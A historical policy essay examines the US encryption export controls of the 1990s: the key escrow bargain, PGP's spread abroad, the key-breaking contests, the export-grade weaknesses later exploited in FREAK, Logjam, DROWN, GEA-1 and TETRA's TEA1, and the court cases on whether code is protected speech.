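In August 1995, the administration proposed to relax the export rules for software with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved party held copies of the keys. A year later it prepared a larger deal of the same kind. CIA director John Deutch explained the strategy in two memos of September 1996, which the agency released in 2000: *Encryption Policy*, to President Clinton and Vice President Gore, and *Modifications to Encryption Proposal*, to Gore alone. Deutch wrote in the first memo that there were no domestic controls on encryption and that "our principal lever is export controls." He had rejected compulsory key recovery because he thought that neither Congress nor foreign legislatures would ban other kinds of private encryption.

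This is more direct evidence than Diffie and Landau offered for their view that the government used export rules to influence the American market. But it concerns only the 1996 key recovery policy and does not show why officials had kept the rules in earlier years.

Gore announced the offer on October 1, and the rule took effect on December 30. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) set out the terms. A company could export 56-bit products without key recovery if it submitted the product for review and filed a plan to develop or market products with key recovery. Approval lasted six months, and to renew it the company had to show that it was meeting the milestones in its plan. The arrangement would end on December 31, 1998. If a product already had key recovery, companies could export it with keys of any length, except to seven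 countries that included Iran, Iraq and North Korea.

Those products had to keep their encryption switched off until officials with legal authority could recover the key without the user's knowledge. Encrypted messages had to identify whoever held the spare key. A company that wanted to hold keys for others had to give the government the names, birth dates and social security numbers of the staff involved. Each staff member needed either a security clearance or both a clean criminal record and a favorable credit check.

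The move to the Commerce Department was part of the same bargain, and Deutch called it "an important carrot." The concession was smaller than it appeared, because President Clinton's order exempted encryption from Commerce's usual requirement to consider whether comparable products were available abroad. The order also stated that courts could not review that question without exposing classified information.

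The administration was divided over the plan. The Justice Department doubted that companies would keep their promises and wanted a law that, after two years, would ban imports of encryption without key recovery. It was also considering a ban on domestic sales. The White House's science office argued that once companies had sold 56-bit products abroad for two years, the government would find it hard to make them stop.

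The Justice Department also objected to letting foreign customers upgrade the non-encryption features of a product they already owned, because they would then have less reason to replace it with one that had key recovery. Reinsch replied that nobody would buy the WordPerfect word processor if they knew they could never get the next version. Controls on one encryption feature could therefore have restricted the sale of ordinary office software.

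By the time of the Commerce Department's report on 1997, 40 companies had filed key recovery plans. The department had approved 32 and rejected none. The plans are weak evidence that anyone wanted key recovery, because companies had to promise it in order to export 56-bit products right away.

### Why escrow failed

In September 1998, Gore announced that exporters of 56-bit products no longer had to promise key recovery. In *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin tried to find out why the policy had collapsed. In early 2021 they interviewed eleven people who had been involved, including former officials, industry representatives and privacy advocates. They weighed four explanations: the spread of cryptographic knowledge, legal challenges, deadlock in Congress, and the industry's fear of losing foreign customers. They concluded that the industry's objections were probably decisive.

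The industry argued that foreigners would not buy a product if the American government could obtain the key. Bruce McConnell, who helped lead the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor." Reinsch recalled that everybody understood the policy could not work unless companies wanted it to. Some companies had seemed willing. In October 1996, eleven of them, including Apple, IBM and RSA, formed an alliance to develop key recovery, and it grew to more than fifty members. But in September 1997 RSA's president, Jim Bidzos, wrote in the New York Times that the FBI's version of key recovery was like giving the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives.

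Opposition from foreign governments strengthened the industry's case. France supported the American plan, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries, declined to endorse key escrow in 1997. The European Commission rejected key escrow that October, warning that people who feared surveillance might stay off the internet. A company that built the American system into its products would therefore have had to sell them in countries whose governments did not want that system.

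In a May 1997 report, a group of technical experts that included inventors of public-key encryption warned that large-scale key recovery would make systems much less secure and more expensive. Jarvis and Martin think such arguments had at most a minor effect, because officials could accept some added risk in return for access. But Jim Dempsey, a privacy advocate, said the experts' report had stopped the government from claiming that it knew what it was doing. Jarvis and Martin also doubt that Blaze's discovery was decisive, since the government was still pursuing escrow three years later.

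Some of the government's preferred customers did not want escrow either. Reinsch noted in 1996 that police forces were reluctant to use it in their radios because it cost more and could interrupt reception for up to ten seconds. American police bought equipment without escrow.

Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, was the only interviewee who did not see industry as a major influence. He gave more weight to court rulings and public anger over privacy. The interviews cannot settle the question, because the eleven interviewees were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier and some had reputations or former employers to defend. The explanations also overlap. The industry's warning about lost sales was persuasive partly because foreign governments and cryptographers had given customers reasons to distrust escrow.

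Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, said that "nobody looked too closely" at whether foreign buyers would really refuse. He suggested that Turkish customers could have kept their keys in Turkey, under the authority of Turkish courts. The study is therefore better evidence that the warning about foreign buyers persuaded officials than that it was true.

### What officials gained

The licensing system gave officials influence over who got strong encryption, and they rarely had to refuse anyone formally. In the 1998 fiscal year, the Commerce Department approved 1,575 of 1,753 applications for encryption exports, denied 13, and returned 165 without a decision. These figures make the system look more permissive than it was, because companies often negotiated with the NSA before applying and might already have changed their products. Others never applied because they expected trouble.

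Those negotiations gave the government influence over the products. Any company that wanted to export encryption had to show officials how it worked. Under the State Department's rules, the reasons for a refusal could be secret, so companies kept their products well within the limits. One company removed all the cryptography from a product even though officials had not told it to, including functions for checking users' identities that it could have exported freely.

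Escrow was supposed to give the government a key to encrypted messages, but it produced very little. By the time the Commerce Department reported on 1997, it had approved four key recovery products and four American organizations to hold the keys. All four organizations were holding their own keys, so investigators would have had to ask for the key from the same organization whose messages they wanted to read.

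## Did the controls stop strong encryption from spreading?

The controls did not stop people abroad from learning how strong encryption worked, and they rarely kept it from anyone determined to have it. But they helped keep it out of the software most people used. For web browsers, the delay was probably about five years.

Strong encryption products were readily available overseas despite the controls. Wolfe called the controls "futile" for this reason in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, and other opponents often said they had failed. But availability is only one part of how encryption spreads. Knowledge of encryption can spread without producing usable tools, and determined people can find tools that most people never install. Ordinary products can also remain weak long after better ones exist, because few buyers choose a word processor or a browser for its encryption.

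### PGP and the Zimmermann investigation

Philip Zimmermann rushed to write the encryption program PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) in the first half of 1991. A Senate crime bill contained a resolution that makers of communications systems should give the government a way to read messages, and he feared that a ban on programs like his would follow. The resolution failed soon after he released PGP.

Zimmermann (2001), in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, recalls sending PGP to two friends. One posted it on Peacenet, an internet provider that political activists used around the world. The other posted it on Usenet, an international network of discussion groups, and marked it "US only" at Zimmermann's request. Zimmermann says he had thought the label controlled where the message went, but it was only advice to readers, and Usenet's computers still copied the message from country to country. In *PGP Marks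 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) added that he had wanted PGP to spread all over the world, but could not say so while under investigation because it would have helped prosecutors prove intent.

Volunteers in many countries adapted PGP to other computers and translated it, releasing version 2.0 in about ten languages in September 1992. By late 1994 very little of the original code remained, according to Zimmermann's *Author's preface to the book* (1995), and PGP encrypted messages with IDEA, a Swiss cipher with a 128-bit key. Much of the program was therefore no longer American in practice.

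The US Customs Service took an interest shortly after PGP 2.0 appeared, and a criminal investigation lasted about three years. On January 11, 1996, federal prosecutors in California announced that they would not charge anyone over the Usenet posting, and they declined to explain why. Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois (1996), suggested in *News Release* that Zimmermann might not have broken the law, or that the government might have feared a ruling that posting a program on an American site was not an export or that the export law was unconstitutional. Diffie and Landau suspect that the publication of PGP's code as a book influenced the decision. The prosecutors warned against inferring any change of policy, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation*.

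The investigation did not stop PGP, and the publicity made it more popular. But the threat of prosecution affected people within reach of American courts. In his 1994 preface, Zimmermann did not name Hal Finney, an American who had worked on version 2.0, because he thought it unsafe to do so. After the case closed, Dubois warned that exporting encryption software was still illegal and that anyone else who did it would probably be prosecuted. Anonymous volunteers could ignore that warning more easily than a company with offices, customers and shareholders.

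### Exporting a program as a book

The government claimed control over encryption source code in electronic form, but it did not try to stop the export of the same code on paper. Zimmermann reasoned that banning a book that anyone could find in a library would be politically difficult. In 1995, MIT Press published PGP's complete source code in a typeface that scanners could read easily.

The foreword warned that the book might not be exportable. Hortmann (1995), who taught mathematics at the University of Bremen, reported in *new source of PGP sourcecode* that international distributors sold it anyway. His students scanned the pages and began converting the images into text. They planned to correct most errors with the help of software and find the rest by trying to compile the code into a working program. Hortmann intended to keep all the intermediate files to prove that the code had come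 from the book and not from an illegal download.

Activists repeated the process on a larger scale in 1997. Zimmermann's company, Pretty Good Privacy, Inc., published the code of PGP 5.0 in a set of books, citing a Commerce Department rule that printed encryption code was not subject to the export regulations. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* describes how a group led by the Norwegian activist Ståle Schumacher bought the books, which came out in mid-June, and took them to Norway. The 12 volumes contained 6,000 pages of code. About 80 volunteers checked the scanned text, according to *Text Formatting in Literary Works*, a pseudonymous posting (Antonomasia, 1997). IEEE's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* reports that the code was on a University of Oslo website by August 13.

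An unlicensed copy had already appeared on a Dutch server, so people who did not mind how the program had left the United States could get it sooner. Scanning mainly gave foreigners a copy they could use without relying on an illegal export.

Scanning and proofreading the PGP 5.0 books had taken dozens of volunteers, but two people did the same job for version 5.5 in roughly 100 hours between Christmas and January 5. *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading* (Camphausen, 1998) relays an account by one of them, Teun Nijssen of Tilburg University, who worked with Schumacher. The new books used visible symbols for tabs and repeated spaces, which scanners often misread, and came with a program that repaired typical errors. An automatic feeder handled about 10,000 pages, including some 3,000 that the men discarded because the first results were poor.

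### Foreign developers and browser add-ons

Companies could also avoid American export law by writing their software abroad and selling it from countries with looser rules. C2Net, an American company, hired a team of programmers offshore. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) reports that RSA and Sun Microsystems acquired foreign expertise and kept it abroad.

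Other foreign companies sold software that made up for the weak encryption in American products. Export versions of the Netscape and Microsoft browsers were limited to 40-bit encryption for most websites. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold WebSecure, which let users keep their browser but routed its traffic through separate programs with a 128-bit cipher. Seguridata in Mexico sold a similar product. Both used RC4, the cipher that American companies could readily export only with 40-bit keys.

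The German company Brokat built the biggest business on this gap. Founded in 1994, it offered banks a 128-bit add-on for customers with export-grade browsers. Its clients included Deutsche Bank, and a government advisory committee reported in 1998 that Brokat had half of the European internet banking market.

Brokat's success shows that the workaround was practical for large organizations as well as hobbyists. But the bank had to buy the add-on and connect it to its website, and customers could not use it on sites whose owners had not done the same. The add-ons therefore worked best where a business already had a strong reason to pay for security.

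### What the product surveys can show

Hoffman and colleagues found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. They asked for information on newsgroups and mailing lists, consulted trade publications and buyers' guides, and searched the web. At least 167 of the products used one of five ciphers that the team classed as strong, such as Triple DES and IDEA. The list left out 128-bit RC4, so the true number may have been higher.

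In three weeks, the team added 149 foreign products to an earlier survey, which had found 656 foreign and 963 American products by December 1997. Some of the increase came from better searching as well as a growing market. Mexico's count, for example, rose from one to six because the researchers discovered five products from a single company. The study was partly funded by Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned for looser controls, and two of its five authors worked for an American security company. These ties are a reason to treat the study's interpretation with caution, although the products and their makers are listed by name and easy to check.

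In 2016, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the count in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*. They asked readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter for examples, then searched app stores, the code-sharing site GitHub and lists on Wikipedia. They found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. Both teams considered their totals incomplete.

These counts show that buyers had many foreign alternatives, but they are much weaker evidence of how many people used them. The 2016 list counts OpenSSL, a library that protects a large share of the world's web traffic, as one product, the same as a free cipher for Arduino, a small circuit board popular with hobbyists. The number of foreign products was also lower in 2016 than in 1999, although far more people were using encryption by then.

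The evidence on quality is thin too. Hoffman's colleagues at the security company had bought or downloaded many foreign products over the years and judged them comparable to American ones on average, but the report describes no systematic tests. Schneier and colleagues found no difference in the advertised strength of American and foreign products, but they relied on marketing material, which does not show whether the products worked as advertised. The Commerce Department and the NSA had warned in a joint 1996 study that some foreign products might be less secure than their labels suggested, and that customers had no good way to tell. The government had an interest in finding fault with foreign competitors, but customers did have trouble judging how secure a product was.

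The 1999 survey could not show whether the controls reduced the availability of encryption around the world, because nobody knows how many products there would have been without the controls. Schneier and colleagues nevertheless wrote that it had shown the controls "did nothing" to reduce availability. The controls may even have increased the number of foreign products, since companies such as Brokat and Baltimore sold products to make up for the weakness of American ones. But many users who might have had strong encryption in an American browser had only weak encryption.

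### Why ordinary products stayed weak

Diffie and Landau opposed the controls but called them "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of encryption, both abroad and inside the United States. Their main reason was the cost of making two versions of a product, which led many companies to sell the weak export version to Americans too.

Diffie and Landau also give a technical reason why companies didn't add stronger encryption for American customers. People buy computer systems to do things like write documents or send messages, and security only supports those uses. Encryption has to fit with the rest of the system from the start to work well, so adding a strong version later was expensive and unsatisfactory. Companies might still have done it if enough Americans had demanded better security, but Diffie and Landau thought that demand had been too weak.

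Netscape is a partial exception because it built two versions of its browser. But most Americans downloaded the one with weak encryption, so the effect was much the same. This is the clearest evidence that the controls reduced security in the United States, although it concerns only one product.

Other sources support this. C2Net's founder, quoted on the blog Financial Cryptography (2008), recalled that most American companies chose to sell "broken products" to customers overseas instead of developing strong ones abroad. He was describing his competitors, so he may have exaggerated. But Commerce and the NSA also conceded in their 1996 study that the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. They also found that American software still dominated world markets, so a weakness in American products could affect users almost everywhere.

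Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History*, repeat the opponents' complaint that there was little evidence the controls were achieving their goals. But they also say the government aimed to delay the spread of strong encryption, and they report that many companies exported weakened products or stayed out of foreign markets. By that account, the controls achieved at least part of their aim.

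Diffie and Landau estimated in 2000 that encryption still protected only a minuscule fraction of the world's communications. Besides the controls, they gave two reasons. Encryption was hard to build into communication systems securely, and it required a large initial investment, while most of the benefit came only once nearly everyone had it. For example, a person who installed PGP could send encrypted e-mail only to others who had installed compatible software.

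This also explains how critics could call the controls both useless and harmful. Criminals, dissidents and foreign officials who knew they had something to hide could look for a foreign program, so the people most likely to be left with weak encryption were those who had never thought about whether they needed something stronger.

### How long was the delay?

No one has measured how quickly strong encryption would have spread without the controls. The dates of the main events support only rough estimates.

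| Outcome | Estimated delay due to the controls | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers abroad learned how strong encryption works | Little or none after 1976 | High |
| Determined individuals abroad got strong tools | Days to about two months for the PGP releases with known dates | Moderate |
| Foreign banks could offer strong encryption to customers with American browsers | About two years | Low |
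| Ordinary browsers had strong encryption | About five years | Moderate |
| Other mass-market software had strong encryption | Anywhere from almost none to seven and a half years | Low |

The estimate for knowledge starts in 1976, when Diffie and Hellman published their paper on public-key encryption. The NSA later asked for changes to a few papers, but the field kept growing. When the US government sought a replacement for DES, foreigners proposed 10 of the 15 candidate ciphers, including the winner. Diffie and Landau credit the export policy with forty years of success before the 1990s, but for much of that time few civilians wanted encryption, so the policy had not been seriously tested.

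Practical skill may have spread more slowly than theory. Zimmermann says that Robert Morris, a retired NSA official, told him in 2004 that the agency had been particularly worried about the release of PGP's source code, because it would show many people how to write such software. This is a secondhand recollection, but the worry makes sense, because a programmer can learn from a working example much that a mathematical paper leaves out. The controls on source code may have delayed that kind of learning before 1991, though it is impossible to say by how much.

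The estimate for individuals comes from PGP. The first version went abroad almost immediately, and the legal copy of version 5.0 was ready about two months after the books appeared. The years before 1991 are harder to explain. PGP arrived some fifteen years after the invention of public-key encryption, but American law had never stopped anyone from writing such a program for use within the United States. Personal computers also had to become common and powerful enough to run it. A quick release also doesn't mean that everyone who needed the program got it. Zimmermann reports that human rights workers in Guatemala and the Balkans and the political resistance in Burma used PGP, but nobody counted the people who lacked the skill to install it or had never heard of it.

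The estimate for banks is less certain because it depends on when they began to need stronger browsers. Netscape released its first browser at the end of 1994, and Brokat had major banks as customers by 1997. That June, the American government allowed Netscape and Microsoft to provide 128-bit encryption for banking.

Browsers provide the best evidence about ordinary users, because Netscape included 128-bit encryption in the version it sold in American shops, where the law allowed it. Without the controls, it would probably have done the same in its free download. The new export rules came into force in January 2000, about five years after the first Netscape browser, and some users waited longer for strong encryption because they did not replace their old browsers immediately.

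The upper estimate for other software runs from the 40-bit agreement of July 1992 to the rules of January 2000. It assumes that companies would have used strong encryption throughout that period if the controls had allowed it. Some would probably have chosen 56-bit DES in 1992, which was stronger than 40-bit encryption but too weak by the end of the decade. Others might have left encryption out, since their customers were not asking for it.

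Ending the controls did not make encryption automatic everywhere. Kehl and colleagues note that Apple and Google announced only in September 2014 that their new phone software would encrypt devices by default. The controls can explain why a 1996 browser had a 40-bit key instead of a 128-bit one, but not why phone makers waited until fourteen years after the rules changed.

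## What did weakened encryption cost?

The 40-bit keys in export-grade products were so weak that by 1997 a graduate student could break one in an afternoon. Export-grade options outlasted the rules and stayed in web servers, mobile phones and police radios for decades. Researchers were still finding weakened radio encryption in 2025. The cost to American companies is harder to establish because the largest estimates of lost sales came from the industry.

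### How quickly could someone break the keys?

A computer that tests a million keys a second needs about 13 days to try every 40-bit key and about 2,300 years to try every 56-bit key. On average, it finds the right key halfway through.

In 1995, a researcher with access to an institute's computers could nearly reach that speed. That July, Hal Finney, who had worked on PGP, posted the encrypted data from a session with the export version of Netscape's browser and challenged people to read it. Damien Doligez of INRIA, a French computer science institute, found the key in eight days, after trying a little more than half the possible keys. He used about 120 workstations and a few larger machines, which together tested roughly 800,000 keys a second. Another group had found the key two hours before him. Netscape replied that breaking one session took about $10,000 worth of computing. A student,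 Andrew Twyman, later did it for $584, although the company whose hardware he used stood to benefit from a low figure.

The time needed to break a key soon fell to hours. In January 1997, the encryption company RSA offered prizes for breaking keys of various lengths. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, announced in *Last nail for US crypto export policy* (1997) that he had broken the 40-bit key in just under three and a half hours. He had linked 250 idle workstations and tested 100 billion keys an hour, according to The Independent's *Security fears give hackers an easy ride in US*. He was somewhat lucky, because trying every key at that rate would have taken 11 hours. Richard Clayton, a Cambridge computer scientist who listed such records, notes that a group organized from Zurich over the internet needed only a few minutes more than Goldberg. The same group went on to break RSA's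 48-bit key, which has 256 times as many possible values.

The 56-bit keys of DES, the government's own standard, took longer to break with ordinary computers, so the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a machine solely to search for them. According to O'Reilly, each of its custom chips contained 24 search units, and each unit tested 2.5 million keys a second. More than 37,000 units were running when the machine found the key to an RSA challenge on July 15, 1998, according to Rambus' *DES Key Search*. The search took 56 hours and covered about a quarter of the possible keys. EFF said the machine cost less than $250,000 and took less than a year to build.

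| Date | Key length | Equipment | Time to find the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40 bits | About 120 workstations and a few larger machines | 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | About 250 workstations | 3.5 hours |
| June 1997 | 56 bits | Thousands of volunteers' computers | About 4 months |
| Early 1998 | 56 bits | Tens of thousands of computers | 39 days |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | EFF's machine | 56 hours |
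| January 1999 | 56 bits | EFF's machine and nearly 100,000 PCs | 22 hours 15 minutes |

EFF's *Cracking DES* gives the details of the last run, which EFF carried out with a worldwide group of computer enthusiasts called Distributed.Net.

EFF's machine would cut the 2,300 years to a little over nine days and could search all 40-bit keys in about 12 seconds. Running continuously for three years, it could have found more than 200 DES keys at roughly $1,000 each, excluding electricity. A second machine would have cost less, since most of the budget went on design. Two months after the demonstration, the government dropped the key recovery condition for exports of 56-bit products.

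The contests proved that outsiders could break the keys, but not that criminals were doing so. A thief looking for credit card numbers would probably have found it easier to break into a shop's computer than to spend hours decrypting one customer's order. The danger was greater for business plans or medical records, because an eavesdropper could store the encrypted messages and wait for faster computers.

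### Why was export-grade code still on the web in 2015?

Web browsers and websites set up secure connections with Netscape's SSL protocol or its successor, TLS. To satisfy the export rules, the designers included a weak option for each main kind of encryption: 512-bit keys for RSA public-key encryption, 512-bit numbers for Diffie-Hellman key exchange, and 40-bit keys for the data itself. By 2015, up-to-date browsers no longer asked for any of these options, but many servers still accepted them. Between March 2015 and March 2016, researchers announced three attacks, FREAK, Logjam and DROWN, that each exploited one of the weak options.

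FREAK depended on browser bugs that affected Internet Explorer, Safari and some versions of Chrome. If someone interfered with the connection, a browser that had asked for strong encryption could accept a weak RSA key. Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, estimated that breaking one server's weak key cost about $100, after which an attacker could impersonate that server.

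Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7 percent of servers with certificates that browsers trusted would accept the weak keys. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, points out in *Attack of the week* (2015) that the vulnerable sites included those of the NSA and the White House, and the FBI's page for reporting tips. He thought that most of the exposed servers belonged to content distribution networks, companies such as Akamai that deliver web pages for many other firms. This probably explains why the 36.7 percent share fell to 6.5 percent within a week, since a few companies could fix many servers. Among the million most popular sites, where more owners had to change their own settings, the share fell only from 9.6 to 8.5 percent.

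Logjam came from a flaw in TLS itself. The server signed the numbers it would use but not the name of the cipher, so a browser could not tell that someone had substituted the export option. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) found that about 82 percent of the vulnerable popular sites used the same 512-bit prime, which came built into many versions of Apache, a widely used web server program. Most of the work of breaking a connection depends only on the prime, so after a week of preparation the team could break individual connections in about a minute.

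DROWN involved an even older protocol, SSL version 2, which Netscape introduced in 1995 and replaced a year later. Modern browsers did not use it, so operators saw little harm in leaving it switched on. But a server that accepted it could reveal information about modern TLS connections that used the same private key. Adrian reports that 17 percent of web servers with encryption accepted the old protocol, but 33 percent were vulnerable. Many of the vulnerable servers that did not accept it shared a key with another machine, often a mail server, that did. The computing for one attack cost about $440, and an attack on servers with certain software bugs took less than a minute on a single PC.

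| Flaw | Weak option | Most popular million sites | Servers with trusted certificates | All web servers with encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | 512-bit RSA keys | 9.6% | 36.7% | 26.3% |
| Logjam | 512-bit key exchange | 8.4% | 3.4% or 4.9% | Not reported |
| DROWN | 40-bit data keys | 25% | 22% | 33% |

The figures date from around the time of each announcement, and *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* gives both Logjam figures for trusted servers. The figures measure how many servers were exposed, and nobody knows how many people lost data. The DROWN researchers had no reason to believe anyone had used the attack before they announced it.

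The weak options lasted because removing them seemed riskier than keeping them. Adrian says the usual advice was to support every cipher so that servers could still work with old software. Keeping an option that no modern browser used caused no visible trouble, but deleting it might cut off a customer. Standards bodies also kept the options in TLS 1.0, which came out in 1999, when the export rules were close to collapse. Green (2016) adds in another *Attack of the week* post that browsers still supported SSL version 2 as a fallback in the early 2000s.

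Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the rules before the mid-1990s protocols took shape. That is probably right, because without the rules nobody would have had much reason to design the weak keys. But programmers and server operators could have removed the keys after January 2000 and instead left them in place for another fifteen years, so they share the blame. The case against the export rules is a little weaker for DROWN, since SSL version 2 had other serious faults unrelated to key length.

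### A weakened cipher for mobile data

European standards bodies also weakened encryption for export. When mobile phone networks spread beyond Europe, these bodies introduced a weaker version of the cipher that protected calls, because export restrictions applied to the original. For the same reason, they weakened the encryption in GPRS, which gave many people their first mobile internet connection in the early 2000s.

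The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) designed the first GPRS cipher, GEA-1, in 1998 with a 64-bit key and kept its workings secret. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021), in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, obtained the design from an anonymous source and found that it provided only 40 bits of security. The cipher uses the key to fill three registers, which are short rows of bits that change at every step. Two of the registers hold 64 bits between them but could start in only 2^40 different states, about 17 million times fewer than the nearly 2^64 expected.

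To test whether GEA-1's weakness could be an accident, the team generated a million random variations of the design. None came close to being as weak. According to ETSI's report on the project, the cipher had to be "generally exportable taking into account current export restrictions." After the study appeared, an ETSI spokesperson confirmed that export regulations had limited GEA-1's strength, according to XDA Developers' *Report insinuates that early mobile data networks were deliberately backdoored*.

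It is less clear which country's regulations were responsible. Beierle and colleagues point to a 1998 French decree that let people import and use encryption without permission if an attacker needed no more than 2^40 tries to break it. The number matches, but the exemption did not cover exports, and the same decree separately exempted ordinary mobile phones. The decree may have mattered for base stations, which companies still needed permission to export from France.

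At the time, most websites did not encrypt their traffic, so the phone network's cipher was often the only protection a user had. TechSpot's *New report finds early cellphone encryption algorithm was intentionally weakened by design* quotes Håvard Raddum, one of the researchers, as saying that millions of users were apparently poorly protected for years "to meet political requirements." A stronger cipher, GEA-2, followed about a year after GEA-1, when governments had eased their rules. The researchers found no deliberate weakness in GEA-2, although they could break it under less realistic conditions. CASA's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* reports that ETSI banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, but some phones still had it in 2021, and the researchers asked manufacturers to remove it.

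### A weakened cipher for police radios

Police forces, armies and emergency services in many countries use TETRA, a European radio standard, and companies use it to control pipelines, railways and electricity grids. ETSI issued it with four secret ciphers for different groups of customers. TEA1, the cipher for general use around the world, officially has an 80-bit key. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels extracted it from a Motorola radio and found that it shortens the key to 32 bits before using it (*All cops are broadcasting*, 2023). An ordinary graphics card could try every possible 32-bit key in 52 seconds.

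The evidence that export rules caused this is stronger than for GPRS, because people involved with the standard have said so. In *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI group responsible for TETRA, told Zetter that a cipher with the full strength of an 80-bit key "wouldn't be exportable." Murgatroyd was not involved in creating TEA1, but Cees Jansen, one of its developers, said the reduction was mandatory for export approval and was part of ETSI's specification, according to Crypto Museum's *TEA1*.

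Murgatroyd's view that 32 bits had probably been enough when the standard came out is hard to believe. The 1992 personal computer that needed a month to find a 40-bit key would have needed about three hours for a 32-bit one, if keys for both ciphers could be tested equally fast. Crypto Museum recounts that the researchers answered the claim by running their program on a 1998 laptop.

Customers could not judge the risk. Radio makers knew about the shorter key but had signed confidentiality agreements, and customers saw an 80-bit cipher. Foreign intelligence agencies may well have known more than the customers did. A 2006 American diplomatic cable about the sale of Italian TETRA radios to Iran described their encryption as "less than 40-bits," according to Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023).

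TEA1 was the only TETRA cipher available to police and armies in countries that European governments considered unfriendly. Zetter's 2025 article *Encryption made for police and military radios may be easily cracked* reports that it was also used in pipelines, railways and electricity grids in the United States. Meijer and colleagues say an attacker who has the key can forge messages as well as read them. Murgatroyd considers forgery much harder, because the attacker would need a false base station. He knows of no attacks on TETRA, though a spy agency that had broken the cipher would not have told him.

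TEA1 is expensive to fix because an operator has to update or replace every device on the network. Meijer and colleagues found no way to strengthen the cipher that would let old and new radios work together. ETSI introduced new ciphers in 2022 and published their designs in 2024, according to *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*.

Some customers add a second layer of encryption, but that may be weak too. In 2025, the same Dutch researchers found a version that cut a 128-bit key to 56 bits, as The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025) reports. Murgatroyd responded that suppliers and customers choose the key length and must always obey export rules, according to heise online's *Digital public authority radio*. This suggests, but does not prove, that export rules were the reason for the shorter key.

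### How much did American companies lose?

Kehl and colleagues report that by the mid-1990s, experts were projecting billions of dollars in potential losses from the export rules. Estimates varied widely. In 1996, the National Research Council's panel thought the affected market was worth at least a few hundred million dollars a year and would grow. The Computer Systems Policy Project, a lobbying group of chief executives from large American computer companies, estimated that by 2000 the rules could put at risk $3 billion to $6 billion a year in sales of encryption products, and $30 billion to $60 billion in sales of the computer systems that went with them.

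The estimates differ mostly because they define a lost sale differently. If a foreign bank rejects a $10 million American computer system because its encryption is too weak, the American company loses the whole order, even though the encryption may account for only a small part of the price. The higher estimate includes all such orders that the rules might affect. The panel's figure was also a minimum for a market that was still small, while the industry was forecasting several years ahead, when it expected far more customers to want encryption.

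The sponsors also had different interests. Congress had asked for the panel's study, whereas the companies behind the higher estimate wanted the government to relax the rules. That does not make their figure wrong, but it gave them an incentive to assume that customers would go elsewhere. People all over the world kept buying American software that a student could crack in a few hours, even though The Independent had declared in 1997 that nobody would.

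Brokat's sales of browser add-ons to banks suggest that some losses were real, but they do not show how many customers rejected American browsers or bought a different company's computers. Measuring the total would require knowing what foreign customers would have bought without the rules, and companies rarely learn why a customer chose someone else. The estimates also covered only sellers' revenue and left out the cost to customers, including the radio operators who had to replace or update their equipment decades later.

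## Did the courts protect code as speech, and would that cover AI models?

Two federal appeals courts ruled in 1999 and 2000 that encryption source code could be speech protected by the First Amendment. The first court withdrew its opinion, and the second left it to a lower court to decide whether the export rules were lawful. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. If judges extended the argument to AI, it would probably give more protection to people who read a model's answers than to companies that publish its weights.

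### What is a prior restraint?

A prior restraint is a rule or order that blocks speech before it occurs. American courts distrust prior restraints even more than later punishment, because the public never gets to judge the material. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, divide them into outright bans on publication and licensing schemes.

Bans on publication are almost always unlawful. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop the New York Times from publishing a classified study of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher say the test is whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country or its people. That wording comes from a separate opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, which only one other justice joined, but it roughly indicates how much the government has to prove.

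The government has met that burden at least once. In 1979, a federal judge stopped the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter containing similar information, so no higher court ruled on the ban.

A licensing scheme requires speakers to get permission before speaking. According to Mark and Scher, courts can accept such a scheme if it sets clear standards for approval, requires prompt decisions, provides for review by a judge and makes the government justify each refusal. A scheme that regulates only the time, place or manner of speech, regardless of its content, does not need all these safeguards.

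The encryption export rules were a licensing scheme, and the State Department's version fell short of constitutional standards because it set no deadlines, gave vague grounds for refusal and provided no review by a judge. Even the Justice Department had thought parts of the munitions rules unconstitutional in 1978. But these flaws would help a programmer only if judges accepted that a computer program was speech.

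### Karn: the book and the disk

In 1994, the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with the source code of several ciphers printed in the back. The department replied that it did not control the book's export. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and the department classified it as a munition. Officials reasoned that the disk was more useful than the book because each program was in its own file, ready to compile.

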